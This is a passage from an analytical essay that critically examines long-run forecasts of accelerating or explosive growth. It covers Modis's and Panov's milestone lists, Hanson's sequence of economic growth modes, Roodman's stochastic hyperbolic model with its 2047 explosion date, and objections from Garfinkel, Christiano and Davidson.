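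Modis's way of merging his sources makes the spacing even more regular. His bins widen by a constant factor going back in time, and he chose them to hold one cluster each, so dates taken from them are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. He says the clusters were already visible on linear plots, so the bins may not have created them, but they did determine which dates counted as one milestone. His entry for about 2 billion years ago combines sex and nucleated cells, which Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's original list counts as separate transitions. Splitting early entries like this one would shorten the ancient gaps and weaken the acceleration.

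In his 2012 chapter, Modis himself suggests that people might space their lists this way because we know more about recent events and fewer stand out the further back we look. This alone, he writes, "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones". In his 2025 paper, he reports that the book's editor had objected vehemently to the passage. He also replies to the concern, arguing that the few most important events should survive the passage of time and that the forecast depends mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for anyone to have forgotten a major one.

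That reply means giving up most of the evidence. A pattern that seemed to cover 15 billion years now rests on five gaps, to which Modis fits a curve with three adjustable constants. The earlier dates matter so little that he could move the origin of spoken language from the milestone at 2.2 million years ago to the one at about 300,000 without affecting the forecast. Besides forgetting old events, people may also overrate new ones.

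If the compiler's position in time shapes the curve, its peak should move as the compiler gets older, and it did. The peak was at about 1990 in the 2002 paper and at milestone 13.7, or about 2015 by the same interpolation, in the 2025 paper. Both peaks fall roughly ten years before publication. This doesn't prove that the pattern is an illusion, because real acceleration that continued after 2000 could also have moved the peak. But someone using the method in 2002 and again in 2025 would have concluded both times that the fastest change in history had just passed.

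### Do independent lists agree?

Korotayev replies to sceptics that two people who worked separately arrived at nearly the same equation. He admits that he seriously doubted both lists and still has many complaints about which events they include and how those events are dated. He began to take the lists seriously when his fits to them matched so closely. He also stresses how different they are. Only one entry has roughly the same name and date in both, and he finds little correspondence between the lists for the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago.

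But if the lists had little in common, the match would support the objection. Two compilers who choose different events but space them the same way will get the same curve. The powers of ten produce an exponent of 1 and an R² near 1, so finding these values twice can't show that the events follow a law.

The lists are also more alike than Korotayev suggests. Almost every entry in Panov's list has a nearby entry in Modis's on a related subject, such as stone tools, burial, farming, writing, the fall of Rome or printing. The two men read different books, but those books describe the same fossils and much of the same history. Modis's thirteen sources weren't fully independent either. He acknowledged in 2012 that the dates he gave to Boyer's list, and his own list, were heavily biased by the other twelve. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class.

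The singularity dates, 2029 and 2027, depend almost entirely on the last few entries in each list, because for an event 10,000 years ago, moving the singularity by 30 years changes the time between the two by only 0.3%. They also depend on the method. Panov's own calculation, in which each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the one before, gave 2004, while Korotayev got 2027 from the same list. Since changing the method moved the date by 23 years, the two-year gap between the lists looks like luck, and Korotayev himself warns that the close agreement involves a large element of coincidence.

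A better test would compare lists compiled in different periods. They should all give about the same date if the singularity is real, but dates near each compiler's own time if it is an illusion. The few early attempts give no clear answer. Korotayev credits the first, in 1909, to the American historian Henry Adams, whose two calculations from human history gave 1921 and 2025. Meyer's four dates from 1947 point to shortly before 2180. These results disagree with each other, and not all of them are close to the compiler's own time.

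Korotayev also makes an argument that doesn't depend on comparing lists. More people means more inventors, so a growing population should bring milestones closer together. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population multiplied by about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, close to the factor of 2.67 by which the gaps shrink. The mechanism is plausible, but this match is little evidence for it. If population follows a hyperbola and each revolution comes 2.67 times closer to the singularity date than the last, the population must have grown by a factor of 2.67 in between, whether or not population growth caused the revolutions. The argument also can't explain Panov's first seven entries, from the origin of life to the first hominids, because there were no inventors yet.

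## Hanson's sequence of economic growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, looked for history's turning points in a single quantity, total world economic output, instead of compiling milestones. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he argues that output has grown exponentially for most of human history and that its doubling time has fallen sharply only a few times. Each period of steady growth is a growth mode. If the changes from one mode to the next resemble each other, they suggest when another mode might begin and how fast the economy would then grow.

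Hanson revised the paper repeatedly, and his forecast changed. In the June 1998 announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a faster mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he expected it within a century, with a doubling time of "weeks, not years". In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) wrote of "days, not years", but said that history only "weakly suggests" this. The version of 3 May 2000 shows how he worked out the dates and growth rates.

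### Two million years of world output

The May 2000 version uses 54 estimates of world product from two million BCE to 2000. Economic historians have direct estimates only for the last century or two. For earlier periods, Hanson used estimates that Brad De Long, an economic historian at Berkeley, had derived from population. When people live close to subsistence, a little more output per person lets the population grow a little faster. De Long therefore inferred output per person from the rate of population growth and multiplied it by population. Hanson expresses world product as the number of people it could have supported at subsistence level.

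Only two of the 54 data points are older than 10,000 BCE. Hanson considered De Long's three early population figures, taken from a 1960 article, to be speculation, and replaced them with estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BCE and about half a million in 750,000 BCE. The first estimate comes from genetic research that could not reject exponential growth during this period, which is much weaker than finding it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calls De Long's series plausible but did not analyse the estimates in depth. Steady growth during the hunting era, which covers more than 99% of the timeline, is therefore largely an assumption.

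### Two ways of combining the modes

Hanson first modelled economic growth as a sum of exponential curves. The slowest curve can dominate for a long time if it starts high enough, but a faster one eventually overtakes it. A sum of four curves fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and a singularity date of 2004. The sum fitted better partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, a level and a rate for each curve, while a hyperbola has at most three.

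One of the four curves had no obvious meaning. It doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. He therefore tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If *x* is the contribution of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is

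(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* = 1, the total is the sum of the contributions. When *a* is very large, the total equals the larger contribution, so growth switches abruptly to the faster rate. When *a* is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson takes a value above 1 to mean that the new mode replaces the old, and a value below 1 to mean that each makes the other more productive.

Hanson prefers the CES version, which needs only three exponentials, again with eight adjustable numbers, and has an average error of 1.7%. In the table, a mode begins to dominate when its contribution becomes the largest. Both sets of results come from the May 2000 version of the paper.

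| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Began to dominate (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Began to dominate (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | 550 million BCE |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

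The first row tracks the largest brain of any animal rather than an economy. Hanson included it as a reference because an economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a brain as big as ours.

The estimate of *a* for farming was 2.4, which makes sense to Hanson because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, and he points out that better farming freed workers for factories while industrial technology improved farms. But industry also reached different countries at different times, and adding up many abrupt national changes would give a smooth world total even if industry replaced farming everywhere it went.

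The date of 2020 for the start of industry looks strange because it marks the midpoint of a change that, with *a* so low, takes centuries. In the formula, the industrial mode's weight in world growth rises from a tenth around 1800 to a half in 2020 and nine-tenths around 2230. Hanson therefore regarded the 15-year doubling time of his own day as a stage on the way to 6.3 years. He repeated this in 2004 in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, where he put the "real" industrial doubling time at about six years.

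### How the next doubling time comes out at two weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that the factor by which growth speeds up at each transition is a new draw from a fixed distribution, and that how much the economy grows before the next transition is a new draw from another. He has only a few past values of each, so he doesn't try to estimate the distributions and instead uses each past value as a possible future one.

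In the CES version, hunting grew about 150 times as fast as brains had, farming about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years by each of these factors gives a new doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The estimates vary much more in the other model because it splits the change to industry into two smaller steps. Its four past speed-ups give doubling times of four years, one year, about five weeks or less than three weeks.

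The dates vary even more. Hanson measures each mode's growth in doublings of world product beyond what the earlier modes would have produced alone. In the CES version, hunting contributed 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had already contributed 9.2 by 2000, so by this measure the next mode was late. He also tried counting doublings only from when a mode begins to dominate. Industry then starts at zero in 2020, and 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years each take about 48 years, which gives a date of 2067.

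| Model and measure | If industry matches the unnamed mode | Farming | Hunting | Brain growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, growth due to the mode | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth due to the mode | | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings while dominant | | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed when Hanson published them. The rest span 130 years, and the choice between the two CES measures alone moves the date based on farming by 91 years. The claim of a transition "within the next century" summarizes this spread. His *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), published in the same month as his first announcement, instead used trends in investment and put fast growth about a century and a half away.

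To show what the change might look like, Hanson drew a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE to 2040.

### Checks against 1900 and 2000

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with actual twentieth-century growth. The sum of exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred CES version predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the year in which industry becomes dominant at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates more reliably than dates.

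The agreement on the growth rate shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it is right, since the world economy had never doubled in six years. The error in timing matters because a 40-year delay in the dominance of industry would move the forecast range from 2067–2120 to roughly 2107–2160. The test was also easier than a real forecast made in 1900, because Hanson had chosen both formulas after seeing the twentieth-century data.

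Growth since 2000 is a fairer test. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, but the CES version does not predict growth that fast yet. In 2020 the two modes have equal weight, so growth should be about half that rate, or 5.7% a year, with a doubling time of 12.5 years. The two formulas give the following increases from 2000 onward.

| Period | CES version | Sum of exponentials | Actual |
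|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2000–2019 | 2.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 2-fold |

The 2014 figure comes from World Bank data in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017). It is probably so low because the World Bank series converts currencies at market exchange rates, which give China and India less weight than a conversion based on local prices. The 2019 figure is the doubling of gross world product mentioned earlier, which amounts to growth of 3.7% a year.

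Both models overestimated growth, and Hanson's preferred one did worse, as it had in the test on 1900. A later transition date would not fix this, because in either formula growth can only speed up as the faster mode gains weight, whereas the actual doubling time lengthened from about 15 years to 19. The slowdown could be temporary, since two decades is short compared with a transition that takes four centuries, and Hanson's data contain fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. But there is no sign yet that the doubling time is approaching six years.

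That weakens the two-week forecast, which starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson restated the forecast in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, writing that the economy doubles about every 15 years, that past transitions sped growth up by a factor of 60 to 250, and that the next doubling time would be between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His range fits a starting doubling time of about six years much better. If the starting doubling time is 19 years, industry grew only about 48 times as fast as farming, and the range becomes four weeks to five months, which would still be far faster than anything in economic history.

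### Two or three transitions

The human part of the series contains two transitions, and brain growth adds a third. If speed-ups and slowdowns were equally likely, three speed-ups in a row would occur one time in eight. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because Hanson identifies a new mode by its faster growth and treats slow periods lasting centuries as fluctuations around the trend.

Hanson accepted in 2008 that the older transitions are speculative and that it would be foolish to be confident that every pattern will continue. But he thought it would also be foolish to ignore the patterns, because earlier transitions are among the few concrete guides to what another would look like. He had argued in the paper that a similar forecast would have sounded just as fantastic before farming or industry. This is a good reason not to dismiss the forecast for its strangeness, but it adds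 little support for the forecast because most fantastic forecasts are wrong.

Holden Karnofsky takes a similar position in *A note on historical economic growth*. He sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but calls Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. He quotes Hanson's paper as saying that the world economy "could see" a dramatic change within a century, which is more cautious than "will likely see" in the May 2000 text.

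Another difficulty is that the quantity that grows changes between Hanson's modes, from brain size before humans to people's output afterwards. In 2008 he suggested that the growth of the universe might be an even earlier mode. In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he instead used genomes, which he describes as doubling about every half billion years, starting ten billion years ago, long before the Earth formed. The series is easier to extend if the forecaster can choose a new quantity for each period. In the CES version, the brain mode also supplies one of the three speed-ups and the latest dates.

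Hanson compares the next transition with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and concludes that another such transition is plausible. A different writer also took the outside view but reached the opposite conclusion. He compared belief in a coming singularity with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had always failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*.

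In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looks to archaeology for support. He says his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit a single smooth curve at least as well as they fit Hanson's sequence of modes, and they do not measure growth rates. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with the May 2000 fit, in which the change to farming was much sharper than the change to industry.

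### How long any mode can last

An economy that doubles every two weeks would grow about a million-fold in 40 weeks, so it would soon run out of energy or materials. Hanson accepts that the world may already be too close to such limits for any faster mode to occur. If it isn't, he expects the next mode to be brief. Even if the economy took two years to double and went through twenty doublings, more than in any earlier mode, the mode would last only forty years. He thinks growth would reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most. The limits would therefore shorten a period of faster growth but not necessarily prevent it.

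A more recent paper, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), challenges Hanson's assumption that growth is exponential within each mode. It reports strong evidence that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain, grows additively in the United States, by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. Additive growth also fitted international data better. Output can still grow exponentially if labour and capital grow fast enough, so the finding doesn't refute Hanson's model, but it does mean that steady percentage growth may not be the natural state of an economy between transitions.

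### Random waiting times

To get his dates, Hanson assumes that modes tend to last for a similar number of doublings, so a mode can be overdue. Transitions might instead arrive at random. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, discusses Thomas Philippon's suggestion that growth breaks have about a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring each year. The average wait would then be 100 to 200 years, and the chance of a break in the next century would be 39% to 63%, however long the current period had lasted. The blog objects that breaks have become larger and closer together over the long run, which a constant probability doesn't explain. A yearly chance of even 0.5% would also make the two-million-year hunting era practically impossible.

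A constant chance per doubling avoids this problem, since a slow economy takes longer to double. By Hanson's rounded 2008 count, the economy doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. Two transitions in 26 doublings average one every 13. At the recent pace of 19 years per doubling, four more doublings would take about 76 years, with a little over a quarter chance of a transition in that time. Counted this way, the same history that made a transition look overdue implies that one is less likely than not this century. But with only two past transitions, the true chance per doubling could easily be half or twice this estimate.

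Hanson considers a different kind of randomness, in which a larger economy gets more chances to discover a new mode. Most of the chances then come in the last few doublings, when the economy is largest, so a transition should occur at roughly a certain size. Someone who knew that size could justifiably treat a new mode as due, but the size can't be measured directly from past modes.

### Machine workers, or a long decline

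The growth series doesn't show what would cause the next mode. In his 2008 article, Hanson reasoned that the cause would have to affect nearly the whole economy. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each too small a share of it, while wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He therefore expected the cause to be machines that could replace human labour, most likely computer emulations of human brains.

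In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson explains why this could shorten the doubling time so much. Factories can already double the stock of machines in a few weeks or months, but machines aren't much use without workers, and the number of workers grows slowly. If factories could also make the workers, the whole economy might double every month or so. This doesn't require an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Hanson regards that as only one of thousands of imaginable feedback loops, almost none of which have changed the world's growth rate.

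His view of what will happen by default has since changed. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (August 2023), he still described growth as roughly exponential apart from rare jumps, but he now concluded that a shrinking population would nearly halt innovation if the number of innovations depends on the size of the economy. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he says that he used to expect continued rapid growth. By default, he now expects an economic decline and a pause in innovation that will begin in about 40 years and last several centuries, until insular groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, make the population grow again.

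The falling birth rates that ended the population hyperbola could therefore also end the industrial mode before another replaces it. Hanson gives human-level AI only an "off" chance of arriving first. He adds in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* that if such AI became cheap enough before the decline had gone too far, machines could replace the missing people and the economy could keep growing.

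## Roodman's single accelerating curve and Garfinkel's objections

Hanson divides economic history into modes with separate growth rates. Roodman tried to describe the same history with one equation, treating farming and industry as bumps on a single long acceleration. He wrote his paper in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy and posted it to a preprint server in 2026. Projected forward, his equation gives infinite world output in about 2047. Later in 2020, Ben Garfinkel reported in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that he had found very little evidence that growth followed such a curve before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel had drafted nearly all of his critique before Roodman's paper appeared and aimed it mainly at an older paper that both men build on.

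### More people, more ideas

That older paper is by the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 set out a mechanism for accelerating growth and fitted it to population estimates going back a million years. The mechanism has two parts. The first is that technology should improve faster when there are more people, because a larger population has more potential inventors and any number of people can use an idea at once.

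The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. Before industrialization, better technology led to more people rather than richer people. A better plough, for example, raised the harvest and more children survived, but the larger population brought income per person back down to subsistence. Population size therefore rose with the level of technology.

Together, the two parts form a loop in which more people produce more ideas, which in turn support more people. This loop makes the growth rate rise with the size of the population, which gives an economic explanation for von Foerster and colleagues' hyperbolic equation.

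Roodman extends the loop to the whole economy. Doubling the workers, land and machines roughly doubles output, and improving technology as well more than doubles it. If people reinvest part of their output in all of these inputs, growth tends to speed up. Textbook models produce steady growth only because economists assume that population or technology grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman shows that when every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs, and the economy either shrinks or accelerates. He therefore considers the long acceleration easier to explain than the steady growth of the last two centuries. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at about the same pace.

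### What the scale effect means

Roodman works with gross world product because he thinks output measures the capacity to innovate better than population does. Without shocks or depreciation, his equation is

growth rate = sY^B

where Y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is hyperbolic. With B at 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The table follows an economy that starts out growing at 1% a year.

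| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after one doubling | 1% | 1.46% | 2% |
| Growth rate after two doublings | 1% | 2.14% | 4% |
| First doubling takes | 69 years | 58 years | 50 years |
| Second doubling takes | 69 years | 39 years | 25 years |
| Third doubling takes | 69 years | 27 years | 12.5 years |
| Output reaches infinity after | never | 182 years | 100 years |

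### Why Roodman adds random shocks

Earlier researchers usually drew a smooth curve and treated each data point's distance from it as an independent error. Roodman objects that the errors can't be independent if an economy's growth depends on its size. An epidemic that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so a single shock affects every later data point. The uneven spacing of the data makes the problem worse, because the first two points are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Even Kremer's more careful method gives inconsistent results for one ten-year step and two five-year steps.

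Roodman solved this with mathematics that financial economists use to price options. His full equation is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The equation describes how output changes over a tiny interval of time, dt. The first term is growth from reinvested output. The second is steady loss, since Roodman estimates δ to be slightly negative. In the third, dW is a random push up or down, and σ sets its strength. Roodman chose the square root, which has no historical justification, because it makes the equation solvable. He warns that it may misstate how random history has been.

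Each run of the equation gives a different history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman shows twenty runs that start from the world economy of 10,000 BCE. Output explodes by 3000 BCE in one, while in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. He also tested the method on simulated histories in which he knew the true B. His estimates varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method.

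Roodman had hoped that randomness would soften the prediction, so that infinite output would become possible but not inevitable.

### An explosion in 2047

Randomness made almost no difference. In Roodman's preferred fit, B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and the median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from 2019 output, the probability that the economy never explodes is about 10^-69.

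The preferred fit uses 35 observations. It begins in 10,000 BCE, well after the origin of language, and includes only one figure per decade after 1950, because short-term booms and slumps in yearly data might hide the long trend. Other choices give somewhat different dates.

| Data used | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
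| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Fitting the equation to population instead of output gives a median of 2175, because births have fallen so far since the 1960s.

The figure of 10^-69 calls for much more caution than the date. It holds only if the equation is right and stays right, which is the point in dispute, and its standard error is about fifty times the estimate. The estimated chance of takeoff, as seen from the distant past, depends heavily on the choice of data. When Roodman includes the figures from before 10,000 BCE, the fitted equation gives early humans a 61% to 98% chance of never taking off. When he starts in 10,000 BCE, that chance falls to about 15% with yearly data after 1950, and to about one in six billion in the preferred fit.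 He suggests that the equation may be too simple to cover both a million years of near-standstill and the few thousand years of growth that followed, and that it may be wrong to use the same constants before and after language emerged.

### Why Roodman does not expect infinite output

Roodman names three things the equation leaves out that would matter more as growth sped up. The first is time, because the equation treats invention and reinvestment as instantaneous. This does little harm when growth is 1% a year but would matter a great deal at 1% an hour. Accounting for these delays alone would still allow output to become enormous. The second is choice, because people would change how much they consume and invest if the economy began to transform itself. The third is physics, because the energy available from the Sun and the Earth's interior limits what an economy on Earth can produce.

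To explore the third limit, he simulated an economy whose natural resources renew slowly and wear down as production rises. Output began to explode about a thousand years earlier than in the version with fixed resources. The same feedback that drove the explosion then used up the resources, and output fell to zero.

Roodman therefore reads the infinity as a sign of instability. Output might rise far above its present level, most plausibly because of AI, or the economy might undermine something it depends on. This reading is easier to defend than a predicted date but much harder to test, because a boom, a collapse or a mixture of the two would fit it.

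### How the curve does on data it has not seen

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* also includes a stricter test. Roodman fitted the equation only to data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the runs. He repeated the test for other dates, each time using only earlier data. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of the runs, even though the fits for those years already included some of the industrial takeoff. All four values since 1990 were low in the simulated range.

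If the equation were right, the results would be spread evenly and no result would help predict the next. Three very high results in a row, followed later by four low ones, suggest that the nineteenth century was a real break with the past. Roodman draws this conclusion himself and says the equation can't fully accommodate the Industrial Revolution.

The next table compares recent growth with Roodman's preferred equation. The middle column shows the growth rate his estimates imply, without shocks, for an economy the size of the world's at the start of each period. The last column shows actual growth, based on his output data.

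| Period | Growth implied by the equation | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

Growth was more than twice the rate implied by Roodman's equation in the 1950s and 1960s and has been below it since about 1980. For the size of the economy in 2019, the equation implies growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth that year was 2.9%. The slower growth has delayed the predicted explosion, so the median date is 2031 using data up to 2000 and 2047 using data up to 2019. The predicted explosion was therefore almost as far away in 2019 as it had been in 2000.

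The random term makes this shortfall look less damaging than it is. At the 2019 size of the economy, typical random swings in the fitted equation are about ten percentage points a year, so a decade of 3.6% growth is within its normal variation even though it implies 6%. Actual growth was far steadier, ranging from 2.9% to 4.3% between 2010 and 2019.

### How much of the early record is guesswork

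Garfinkel's main objection is that the data are unreliable. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so economists calculate it by multiplying weak estimates of population and income per person.

Roodman's income figures before 1 CE are close to assumptions. He sets income at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier, which is the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for subsistence. For later dates he uses Maddison's estimates for 1 CE, 1000, and 1500 onwards, and fills the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. This method makes income dip slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. De Long's alternative series shows income rising between 1 and 1000 CE, while Maddison's shows it falling.

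Income per person changes so little in this series before 1500 that nearly all the early growth in output comes from population growth. Roodman relies on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his population figures. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but he warns that they aren't independent, because each compiler has copied or adjusted earlier ones. Some are based on how many people a given type of farming could support. Those figures can't be used to test whether better technology made populations grow, because the estimator has already assumed that it did.

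Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Figures for earlier periods are no more reliable. Roodman checked the source of Hanson's estimate of half a million early humans, a paper by Kenneth Weiss, and found that the paper's own figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained an error.

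Roodman tested whether bad ancient data could distort his results. When he cut the oldest figures by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, the predicted explosion moved only to 2050. When he multiplied the oldest by 2.7, again with smaller changes to later ones, it moved to 2043. But this test shifts all the early figures in the same direction, so it doesn't show the effect of an error in a single figure, which can create or remove an acceleration.

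In Roodman's series, for example, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. Its doubling time falls from about 1,850 years in the first period to 1,080 in the second, which looks like acceleration. But if the true figure for 1 CE was 250 million, the doubling times were about 1,680 and 1,850 years, and growth slowed slightly. An error of that size is well within the margin of 75% either way that Roodman's source gives for that date.

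### One curve or separate revolutions

Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that this may have been a one-off change instead of the continuation of an old trend. He also examined recent archaeological estimates of population, which are based on the number of radiocarbon-dated finds in a region. He considers these better grounded than the traditional estimates, and thinks they weigh slightly against hyperbolic growth. In several regions, population seems to have surged around the time intensive farming began. He also thinks Kremer's model probably exaggerates the role of invention in early growth, much of which could have come from clearing land and spreading existing crops.

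The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the single curve in a reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the population figure for 1 CE could easily be wrong by enough to remove the apparent acceleration before 1500, but argued that this mostly leaves the debate where it started. Like Hanson's sum of exponentials, a theory of three separate periods has more adjustable numbers than one curve, so a better fit would be only weak evidence for it. The three-period theory also fits badly after 1500, the only period with reasonably good data, because growth rose gradually over several centuries. As for the archaeological surges, Christiano found that random growth along a single curve often produces histories that look like two separate periods.

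Garfinkel answered that a change from farming to industry could easily take a few centuries and need not look like one exponential curve replacing another. He also pointed to potatoes and maize, which reached Europe and Asia from the Americas after 1500 and may have caused much of the population growth. The arrival of new crops could speed up growth for a time without any general law behind it.

Christiano's point about simplicity is weaker because the single curve fails its own tests at the Industrial Revolution, the best-documented acceleration on record, and fits poorly again in recent decades. A theory of separate revolutions fits those facts better, but only because it predicts so little about when the revolutions should occur. Roodman also objects that the sum of exponentials has little theoretical basis. Taken literally, it means that the seeds of every economic revolution, including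 future ones, already existed at the start of the data, which in Hanson's version was two million years ago.

A series of separate revolutions could also produce explosive growth. Roodman observes that if each of Hanson's growth modes is much faster and shorter than the last, the series reaches infinity at a finite date. On the historical question, Karnofsky cautiously sides with acceleration in *A note on historical economic growth*, calling it a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past data.

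### Is B equal to one, or just above zero?

The dispute was partly about what Garfinkel had tested. He defined hyperbolic growth as growth whose rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, or B = 1. Kremer's estimates of B for population were close to that, at 1.03 and 1.22 depending on the data.

Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is above zero, since any positive value leads to infinity at a finite date. Evidence against B = 1 might not count against B = 0.55. Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. He explained that he had started by testing B = 1 and had only partly revised his document. He added that the archaeological data could offer at least weak evidence on whether B was closer to 0 or 1.

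Roodman's results support Garfinkel on B = 1, because the estimate of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, is nine standard errors below 1. But the lower value also makes Roodman's own claim harder to check against ancient data. Population in his series grew 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. If B were 1, the growth rate should also have risen 42-fold, which even poor data might reveal. With B at 0.55, it should have risen only about eightfold, which is much harder to detect in data with errors of 75% or more.

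Garfinkel also fitted a version of the equation to population data up to 1700. The range for B was roughly -0.2 to 0.5, so the data were compatible with both exponential growth and a fairly strong scale effect. Most of the evidence that B is clearly positive must therefore come from after 1700, when both sides agree that growth accelerated.

### Davidson's argument from ignorance

A third position is that nobody understands long-run growth well enough to choose between these accounts. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Extending that trend rules out such fast growth, while extending the 10,000-year trend makes it likely within decades. Davidson gives both trends some weight, favoring the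 recent one for the near future and the longer one for later in the century. He thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise in the growth rate, because it has risen greatly before for reasons that remain uncertain.

This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't show how likely another rise is. The long trend is also a poor guide to timing. Davidson estimates that growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The second tenfold rise took about a thirteenth as long as the first. If the third had been shorter by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s. Roodman's data first show growth above 3% in the 1950s, which would move that date to about 2000. Growth had still not reached 30% when Davidson wrote.

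Expert opinion gives little support to the long trend. Davidson cites a survey in which every economist thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. He notes that the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century figures and had not asked about explosive growth.

To explain why growth stopped accelerating, Davidson argues, like Alexander, that falling birth rates broke the loop between people and ideas. He dates the break to about 1880, shortly before the acceleration ended. In his account, rich economies have since added researchers while ideas have become harder to find, and the two effects have balanced. If AI could do most human work, including research, output could again buy more workers, in the form of machines, and the loop could restart. If it can't, slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers, and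 Davidson finds stagnation highly plausible too.

This explanation supports the mechanism behind the 2047 date but undermines the date itself. If the loop broke in 1880, we can't project forward from 2019 using a scale effect estimated partly from earlier centuries without accounting for the break.

### Productivity that grows by a fixed amount

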